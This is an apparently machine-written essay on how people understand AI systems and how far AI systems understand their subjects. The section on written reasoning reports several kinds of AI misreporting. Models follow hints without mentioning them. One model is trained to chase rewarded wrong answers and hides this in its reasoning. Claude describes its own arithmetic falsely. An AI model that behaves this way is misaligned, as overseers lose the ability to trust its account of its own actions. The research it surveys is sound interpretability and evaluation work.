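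Chen and colleagues suggest other ways to help people understand AI systems, based on their accounts of understanding. On a model-based account, researchers should help people form a picture of the relevant parts of the system. On an ability-based account, they should help people answer "what if" questions, or report how well the system performs in a range of familiar settings. If understanding a system depends on knowing its history, people should see some of the training data. Chen and colleagues think that communicating a system's subjective experiences is still science fiction.

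Training data can suggest what a system might have learned, but a developer still has to test whether it did learn it.

### Four combinations

There is a plausible case for each combination of the two kinds of understanding.

| | The system understands the phenomenon | The system does not |
|---|---|---|
| **People understand the system** | The Othello model | The wolf and husky classifier |
| **People do not** | AlphaZero | Deep Patient |

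Researchers don't know every step of the Othello model's calculations, but they know that it represents the board and how this representation affects its moves. Once people knew that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier used snow to tell wolves from huskies, they could predict its mistakes, but the classifier had learned very little about wolves.

AlphaZero's results are strong evidence that it understands chess, at least in the sense of being able to play it, but even grandmasters often can't say why it chose a move. Deep Patient is a network that predicts illnesses from medical records. Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* quotes one of its developers: "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Deep Patient predicted some illnesses better than competing models, but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers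 suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is only weak evidence of illness. This suggests that Deep Patient had partly learned when doctors order tests, not just who develops a disease.

These examples show that neither kind of understanding guarantees the other. Both kinds come in degrees, and the examples don't show how often they occur together. The left-hand column also depends on accepting that machines can understand at all. Searle would leave it empty, but he could still agree that people's understanding of the Othello model doesn't make the model itself understand anything.

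### Does the contrast disappear if understanding is an ability?

Someone with a purely ability-based account could object that the comparison exaggerates a small difference. If understanding consists only in abilities, it doesn't matter whether the engineer has a true explanation in her head or the AI system has a model inside it. Both just have to be able to predict, control, explain and re-create their targets. And if the AI system were never wrong, its outputs would always match the world, so even the two answer keys would agree.

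The question "Does S understand T?" has the same form whether S is a person and T is an AI system's decision, or S is an AI system and T is a phenomenon. If understanding is an ability, there is also less to establish about what goes on inside S. But T still determines which answers are correct. The correct answers about the system match the correct answers about the phenomenon only where the system is right, and people most need to understand a system when it might be wrong.

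The two kinds of understanding would differ even if a system made perfect predictions, because editing a lactate value in a patient's record can change the model's score but doesn't treat the patient.

Chen and colleagues also ask whether ability tests depend on assumptions about structure, because an evaluator has to decide which features matter and which changes should make no difference. The lender example suggests that they do. An examiner who didn't know about the one-third rule would have had no reason to ask about the applicant on £45,000. He might find such a case by trying enough applicants at random, but this is harder when a system has thousands of inputs.

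### Learning about the world through an AI system

A scientist may want to understand a disease but not the AI system she uses to study it. In this third relation, the understander is a person, the target is the phenomenon, and the AI system is a tool. Her understanding is again correct if it matches the world.

Sullivan argues that evidence linking the tool to the phenomenon matters more than understanding the tool itself. Her simplest example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. After enough moves, the board was segregated, even though the rule required only 30% of a coin's neighbours to match it.

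People can run this model with coins or in any programming language and learn the same things about neighbourhoods. Its value as an explanation depends on whether real people move house for the reason the model assumes. Until researchers had evidence on this, the model showed how segregation could arise, but not why it had arisen anywhere. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

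She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One identifies **melanoma**, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking the appearance of a mole to cancer, so the network can help people understand why a mole needs a biopsy.
- **Deep Patient** can suggest patterns worth investigating, but the reasons for many of them remain uncertain.
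- A third network guessed people's **sexual orientation** from dating-site photographs. Shown a gay and a straight person, with five pictures of each, it could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both orientation and facial features. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which hormones before birth don't explain.

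Sullivan concludes that differences in link uncertainty, not opacity, explain why people can learn so much more from the melanoma network.

The comparison shows that opacity isn't the only obstacle, but it doesn't show that people can ignore how a network works. The problem with the third network is partly how it works, because it relies on grooming. Suppose doctors had often photographed suspicious moles next to a ruler, and the melanoma network had learned to look for rulers. The medical evidence about moles would be just as good, but it would no longer be a reason to learn about moles from the network.

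Sullivan allows for this, since she thinks people need a general idea of what a network relies on and that saliency maps can help provide it. In later work, she says that the high-level features a model uses matter, and its inner details do not. This claim is more defensible, but finding out which features a network uses can be hard, as the failures of some saliency maps showed.

### Why explain the tool at all?

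Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, gives more weight to explaining AI models. He borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. In Mayr's example, a warbler migrates on a particular day because cold air has arrived, the proximate cause, and because there is little food in winter, the ultimate cause. Boge thinks that explainable AI likewise has a proximate aim, to explain some aspect of a model to somebody, and an ultimate aim that depends on where people use the model.

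In medical practice, he suggests, the ultimate aim is to save lives by getting people to accept the most reliable methods. At a conference he cites, attendees had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot that nobody could explain, with a 2% risk. All but one chose the human. In law, the ultimate aim is to decide who is responsible. If an explanation shows an employer that a hiring system ranked an applicant last because she is a Black woman, the employer is responsible for acting on that ranking.

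Some of these aims don't require the explanation to be true. A reassuring but false account of the robot could persuade patients to choose it, and more of them would survive. But a false account of the hiring system couldn't help an employer discover what the system had done. So a hospital or company that says an explanation "works" needs to say which aim the explanation served.

In science, Boge thinks, the ultimate aim is to understand phenomena. He describes three routes from an AI model to that aim:

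- Scientists explain how the model makes its predictions, and learn a new way to study the phenomenon.
- They find out which variables the model relies on, then build a separate theory that makes the same predictions and explains them.
- They learn from the model's outputs directly, as Sullivan proposes.

Boge expects the direct route to give much weaker understanding. The parts of a simulation usually stand for parts of the world, as Schelling's coins do. But a trained network starts out representing only an overall connection between inputs and outputs, so scientists can't assume that anything inside it corresponds to a cause.

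Scientists can sometimes learn a new principle by studying a computer's result. Krenn and colleagues report that a computer search for new experiments in quantum optics found one with far more entanglement, a type of link between particles, than the scientists had expected. The scientists worked out the principle behind the result and can now use it without a computer. Krenn and colleagues also say that if an AI system discovered the best possible battery material, this wouldn't count as scientific understanding unless chemists could apply the underlying principles elsewhere. These examples suggest testing people's understanding by taking the AI system away and seeing what they can still do.

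### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They wanted to know whether AlphaZero had ideas about chess that human players lacked, and whether people could learn them. They began by looking inside AlphaZero:

1. They searched its internal activity for directions that corresponded to plans lasting several moves. Among the directions that fitted, they chose the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its components, to keep the concept as simple as possible.
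2. They kept concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
3. They discarded concepts that another AI system couldn't learn from examples.
4. They used the remaining concepts to choose chess puzzles.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve some of the puzzles. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

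| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before studying | Matched it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Each test had four puzzles per concept, so the first three players had 12 puzzles and the fourth had 16. Together, they matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The scores could also be too low, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

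One concept was to prioritise space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles on this concept, but rejected its move in a later one because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably hadn't learned the concept. They suggest that human players rely on rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which AlphaZero never learned to favour.

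The grandmasters in this study were scored against AlphaZero's choice of move, so their scores measure how well they could predict an AI system. The scores are evidence about chess only because we have separate reasons to think AlphaZero's moves are good, such as its playing strength and experts' ability to check its calculations move by move. Doctors who learned to match a sepsis model's scores might have no comparable reason to think they had learned about sepsis.

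The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they learned about chess. In one position, a player had moved a bishop to a natural square. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the player explained that a more aggressive bishop move was better because it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, which makes one of Black's plans worse and gives White a target to attack. The player's comment explains the position without mentioning how AlphaZero works.

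The study gives some support to both Sullivan and Boge. The grandmasters improved without knowing anything about AlphaZero's internal activity, but the researchers had to examine that activity to find the concepts.

### The dispute over 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians now face a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published, in 372 groups, the results it judged significant.

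Some mathematicians were deeply impressed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had achieved one of the results, on the Riemann hypothesis, would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. But more than two dozen Fields medallists had already published an open letter warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. After the release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged researchers to stop working with OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Zhu and colleagues quote the association's call for a "vision of science that centers human understanding".

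The critics have several complaints, and each needs its own evidence. One is that some results are wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results have versions that a computer can check. A program such as Lean can confirm that every step of a proof follows, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

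Critics also object that OpenAI disclosed neither the model's name nor its prompts. This makes the AI system harder to understand, but not necessarily the mathematics. A mathematician who can follow a proof can see why the theorem is true, however the model found it. Tom's Hardware reports a claim that the results have little benefit because nobody can see how the model got from prompt to solution, but that goes too far.

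The more serious complaint is that some of the proofs aren't readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Publishing the prompts wouldn't have helped him, and a computer check wouldn't have helped much, because it would have confirmed that the theorem was true without showing him why.

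A formally checked proof is a difficult case for Sullivan's view because it leaves almost no uncertainty about whether the result holds, yet people may still understand very little from it. Sullivan is right that they don't need to know how the network works, but evidence that a result is correct isn't enough for understanding if the result comes in a form nobody can use.

The manuscripts also give mixed evidence about whether the model itself understands mathematics. Correct solutions to open problems are impressive evidence of ability, because the model can't have memorised them. But we can't tell from the manuscripts how often the model is right, because the company selected what to include. Krenn and colleagues' standard also requires a system that understands something to be able to explain it to an expert, and this model failed to do so in at least one case.

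It is too early to say how much people will learn from the release. The grandmasters worked on a few dozen positions that researchers had chosen for teaching, whereas mathematicians received hundreds of papers at once. Zhu and colleagues argue that developers should treat human understanding as a goal in its own right, even when an AI system no longer needs people to correct its errors, but they have examined this proposal only in two hypothetical cases. A useful next step would be to adapt the AlphaZero study to mathematics. Researchers could have mathematicians study one of the verified proofs, then test whether they can use its ideas to solve a related problem without the model.

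## Can explaining a system's decisions show whether it understands?

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate system learned rules that people could read, including the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

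Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the cause in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate was below average. The rule was true of the records, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, since the networks were trained on the same data. They knew how to correct for asthma, but they couldn't see what else might need correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy made pneumonia safer. The researchers chose a simpler, readable model instead.

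Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 1,542 of whom had died. It calculates each patient's risk as

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is the baseline risk. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Doctors can inspect every curve, and researchers can redraw or remove one without retraining the rest. The model was also slightly more accurate than the others that Caruana and colleagues tried on these records.

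Once again, asthma lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

People understood this model well enough to see its mistake, but whether it counts as a mistake depends on what the model is meant to predict. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the original model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare with the care they actually get. It needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment, because they need to know what pneumonia itself does to people with asthma.

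### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice this kind of problem. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. It then labeled 60 more pictures "wolf" if they had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that had most influenced the classifier, and answered both questions again.

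| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so the second look may have helped too. The shortcut was also easy for the students to spot, since snow is visible and obviously not part of a wolf. Even so, the change is large for such a small study.

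Explanations can also help when accuracy is misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their classifier of messages about atheism and Christianity with a version trained on cleaned-up data. The original was more accurate on messages kept out of training (94.0% versus 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from other sources (57.3% versus 69.0%). Crowdworkers who saw explanations from both were good at picking the version that would do better in the real world.

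*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that ordinary tests miss such faults because the test data often contain the same accidental patterns as the training data. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) cites a case in which networks trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital system took the scan, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

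### Why mistakes are easier to show than understanding

In the asthma and snow cases, people could tell from what they already knew that a model was relying on the wrong thing. One such discovery can be enough to reject a claim that a model understands its subject. An explanation that reveals no problem is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the model may also rely on something the explanation leaves out or use the right feature in the wrong way.

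The pneumonia model's use of blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage, illustrates this. High levels raise the predicted risk, as doctors would expect. But the model also predicts a lower risk for patients with no recorded measurement, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. A doctor who learned only that the model used blood urea nitrogen would probably have approved.

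Even a complete explanation describes only the model, so someone has to compare it with independent knowledge of the disease. People without medical training can question the asthma rule, but according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors suggested where it came from.

When experts don't know the answer, a real discovery and a quirk of the records can look the same. The pneumonia model's risk curve jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump could reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the oldest patients differently, or it might be an error in the model. They could ask these questions only because the model was readable, but they needed other evidence to answer them. They also warn against treating the model's curves as causal. An expert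 who deleted every surprising curve could remove real effects along with errors.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A developer checking a new model usually doesn't know what shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would help. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to judge bone age from hand X-rays. They also planted other shortcuts, including a striped pattern and a blurred background.

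To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to images that the network had placed in other age groups. They called the network flawed if adding the tag changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. In sound networks, the figure was below 10% for every planted shortcut.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, saliency maps highlighted it. The maps didn't reliably reveal the blurred background. They also tended to highlight the tag in networks that ignored it, so a highlighted tag didn't prove that a network was using it.

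Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, with warning |
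|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a kind of saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which measures reliance on a named concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still lowered its rating from 4 to 3, so calling them useless seems too strong. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer that unsure could easily approve the model. The training images made people equally cautious about the sound model, so they didn't help people tell the two models apart.

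*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. The comparison can show that the explanations contain useful information, but a developer who suspects that a model uses a shortcut usually doesn't have a shortcut-free version to compare it with.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that splits an image model's internal activity into concepts and looks for possible shortcuts among them, without needing the shortcuts labeled in advance. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether a concept the method flags is a shortcut or a legitimate clue.

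Explanations can also make people worse at judging a system. In user studies, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that people who saw uninformative explanations predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw none. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) gave crowdworkers explanations of a biased model with three different amounts of "trust junk", material that can make a model seem more trustworthy than it is. As its title indicates, the trust junk led to unjustified support for the model.

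### Two questions for a language model

An observer can ask a language model to explain a phenomenon or to explain its own answer. Bieger and Thórisson's explanation test is about explaining the phenomenon, but one of their examples mixes the two requests.

Bieger and Thórisson imagine a system that has labelled a picture "dog". They would prefer it to explain the label by citing fur, two ears, two eyes, a nose, a mouth, four legs and a leash rather than pixel values. This could be a perfectly faithful explanation of the system's decision, since many dogs in photographs are on leashes, but the leash doesn't belong in an explanation of what makes an animal a dog. The system may even be using the leash as a shortcut, like the classifier that used snow in the background to identify wolves.

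Explaining a decision and showing understanding are particularly easy to confuse with a language model, because the same paragraph can do both. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example in its study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

The researchers used circuit tracing, a method for following some of the steps inside a model between a prompt and its answer:

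1. They train a replacement model to imitate the original's internal activity. The original's neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The replacement uses "features", which often correspond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas.
2. For a given prompt, they draw a graph of which features activated or suppressed others on the way to the answer, and remove the links that hardly mattered.
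3. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Claude correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento.

The researchers found two main paths for computing 36 + 59. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

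When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They also traced how it had produced the sum in that conversation and found the same features as before.

Claude's reply correctly explains how to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't describe how Claude added them. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic suggests that this may be because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally.

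Claude may still understand addition even though its account was false. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in very different texts. In one, Claude had to predict the year of a journal citation. The volume number was 36, and volumes counted up from 1959, so the year was 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Claude evidently had a way of adding that it could apply outside arithmetic questions, which is much better evidence of understanding than reciting the schoolbook method.

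In other cases, a model's explanation does match what the researchers find inside it. They told Claude about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check. Claude suggested visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

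Anthropic also describes a case where Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation. This is weaker evidence than the addition study, because circuit tracing could have missed the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

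### How often does written reasoning mention what influenced an answer?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much this reasoning reveals about how a model reached its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

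Restricting the count to those cases matters because a model's reasoning need not mention a hint that didn't affect its answer. But if the professor's opinion changed the answer, reasoning that discusses only the subject of the question leaves out an important cause.

The same researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in five of the six task environments its reasoning mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

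Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran more than 9,000 tests with hints on 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, but reported noticing them when asked. Telling the models that someone was watching didn't make them mention the hints more often. Hints about the user's preferences were the ones the models followed most often and reported least.

Mehta concludes that the models see the hints and choose not to report them. It is plausible that they see the hints, but the evidence doesn't establish that they choose not to report them, because asking a model directly about a hint also suggests what to say. When Mehta instructed models to report hints, they reported some that didn't exist, and their answers became less accurate. An admission is therefore useful only if the observer knows how often the model admits to things that didn't happen.

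*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, raises two further problems for all these tests. A language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single match or mismatch proves little. Asking for an explanation can also change how well the model performs. Researchers need to repeat their tests and check that they are explaining the behaviour they set out to study.

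### Explanations that help predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They argue that tests with hints will become less informative as models get better at ignoring the hints. To show the lack of alternatives, they quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable tests designed to measure whether reasoning was faithful. They prefer to ask whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next, applying the idea of simulatability to the model's own explanations.

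They gave 18 models descriptions of people from data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a person and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would answer about a similar person, who differed in at most two features. They made one prediction with the explanation and one without it. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the researchers calculated

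gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for instance, it removes a third of the errors, a gain of 33%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%.

However, for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could stay on course and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle implied that it would stay on course again.

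These results show that explanations often contain information about how a model will behave, but not that they describe its internal steps. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would let an observer predict its answer to almost any sum it gets right, even though Claude doesn't add that way.

The measure also never compares a model's answers with the true diagnoses, so a model that accurately explained its mistake about asthma would score well.

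### Can a model report its internal states?

Mayne and colleagues also compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behavior, even when the other explanations came from a stronger model. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to themselves.

A model's explanations could agree with its answers even if the model never examined how it reached those answers. The same assumption, such as that chest pain matters more than age, could shape both. Another model with different assumptions about heart disease would then write a less useful explanation of the first model's answers.

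Felix Binder and colleagues tested self-knowledge more directly in *Looking Inward* (2024) by training models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even when the second had been trained on examples of that behaviour. This advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) manipulated models' internal activity instead of relying on behaviour alone. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The conversation never mentioned the concept, so the model couldn't find the answer by rereading the text. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept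 about 20% of the time.

A system's ability to notice a concept that a researcher has artificially added to its internal state is better evidence of access to that state than a fluent explanation is, because the researcher knows what was added. But the system failed in most trials, and noticing an added concept is much simpler than accurately explaining why it recommended a treatment.

### What a good self-explanation is evidence of

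Suppose a language model gives a patient a high sepsis score and writes that her rising lactate suggests her tissues aren't getting enough oxygen. If a specialist confirmed that this is medically sound, the explanation would be some evidence that the model understands sepsis. The evidence would be stronger if the model could also answer unfamiliar questions about how lactate changes during the illness. But the explanation wouldn't show that the model used this knowledge to produce the score. Claude, for example, can say that it carried the 1 when adding two numbers even though it didn't.

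The doctor could change the lactate value in a copy of the record to check whether the score depends on it. But the pneumonia model would pass the same check for asthma.

An explanation that passes both checks supports the stronger claim that the model relied on something relevant and had a sound account of why it matters. But separate parts of the model could still have produced the account and the score, so an evaluator would also want to see whether suppressing the model's internal representation of the illness changes its score, as it changed Claude's suggestion in the preeclampsia case. The evaluator would still have to test the model on patients unlike those it had already seen.

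A poor self-explanation, or none, is weak evidence about whether a system understands. Claude incorrectly described how it adds but could still add in unfamiliar settings. The Othello model had an accurate internal representation of the board but couldn't have described it, because it can only output moves.

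## Does safe reliance require either kind of understanding?

A clinic could use an AI system safely without knowing whether the system understands medicine, as long as the clinic had another good reason to rely on it. Suppose a skin clinic is considering a tool that labels photographs of moles "melanoma" or "harmless". The clinic could rely on the tool because it did well in trials, because it seems to have learned something true about skin cancer, or because people at the clinic know how it works. Researchers have defended all three reasons but disagree about which ones the clinic needs.

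### Trust and warranted trust

Researchers often say that explanations increase trust in AI, but more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in terms of a "contract", which is whatever people expect of the system. The clinic's contract might be that the tool will find nearly all melanomas in patients like its own. A doctor trusts the tool if she believes it will keep this contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The tool is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and her trust is warranted if it results from the tool's trustworthiness.

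Trust in an AI tool can be unwarranted even if the model is good. Suppose a doctor trusts a tool because its interface is polished. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so the two often go together. But she would trust the tool just as much if the model got worse, so her trust is unwarranted.

Jacovi and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether people's trust in a system depends on how good the system is. Researchers measure how much people trust the system, make it better or worse, and measure trust again. For example, suppose doctors accept 80% of the answers from a tool that is 95% accurate, and researchers replace it with a version that is 70% accurate. If the doctors still accept 80%, their trust didn't depend on how good the tool was. If they now accept 55%, at least some of their trust did.

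The experiment has to give the doctors the evidence they would normally get. A doctor who trusts the tool because an independent laboratory tested it has a good reason, but she wouldn't notice if someone secretly replaced the tool unless the laboratory tested the new version and told her the result.

People can also trust a system to be right for particular groups rather than on average. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is right more often for some groups of people. Say it is right 90% of the time for one half of the population and 10% of the time for the other. Someone who knows this can rely on it for the first half, but couldn't rely on it for anybody if they knew only the 50% average.

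In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, a panel of international experts agreed that people should promote only warranted trust in medical AI. Explanations don't always produce warranted trust. According to the review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, they can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how developers present them and how clinicians interpret them.

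### The argument from medicines

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues against requiring a causal model of the illness and the principles of treating it to justify a computer's medical advice. Some people want the system, or the expert who relies on it, to provide this justification because they think accuracy is not enough to justify trust. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. They still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder, although nobody is sure why it works. Doctors are justified in using these treatments because there is evidence that they help patients.

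London also thinks that a convincing theory can do harm, because doctors may accept it instead of testing whether the treatment works. Heart drugs are a well-known example. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them, expecting this to save lives. But in a large trial, two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. Of the 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

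Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base this position on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Most people can't explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can likewise be justified in believing a medical black box's diagnosis if there is good evidence that the system is reliable. This evidence can come from checks against known data, tests of whether small changes upset the results, the system's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

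They don't think explanations can replace such evidence, because the doctor would also need a reason to trust the program that produced the explanation. She does need one, but she could get it by changing the photograph and checking whether the tool's answer changes as the explanation implies.

Durán and Jongsma add that reliability justifies believing a result but does not by itself justify acting on it. Even if a frail 95-year-old is correctly diagnosed with a slow-growing skin cancer, whether he should have surgery depends partly on what he wants. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between justified belief and justified action.

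### Where trials run out

A trial supports reliance on a system only if its conditions resemble those in which people will use the system. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the test data must be accurate and representative, the world must not change much afterwards, and the score must measure what people care about. The skin clinic could have trouble meeting each of these requirements.

Some melanomas are pale, with little or no dark pigment, which makes them hard to recognise. Suppose the tool's trial includes 200 melanomas, ten of them pale. The tool finds 188 of the 190 ordinary melanomas but only two of the ten pale ones, for a total of 190 out of 200, or 95%. At a clinic where a quarter of melanomas are pale, the same tool would find only 79%.

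Reporting the pale melanomas separately would expose this problem, but ten cases are too few to rule it out. A tool that misses 26% of pale melanomas would still have about a 5% chance of finding all ten. A perfect score on a rare condition is weak evidence, and the trial provides no score for a condition that nobody thought to include.

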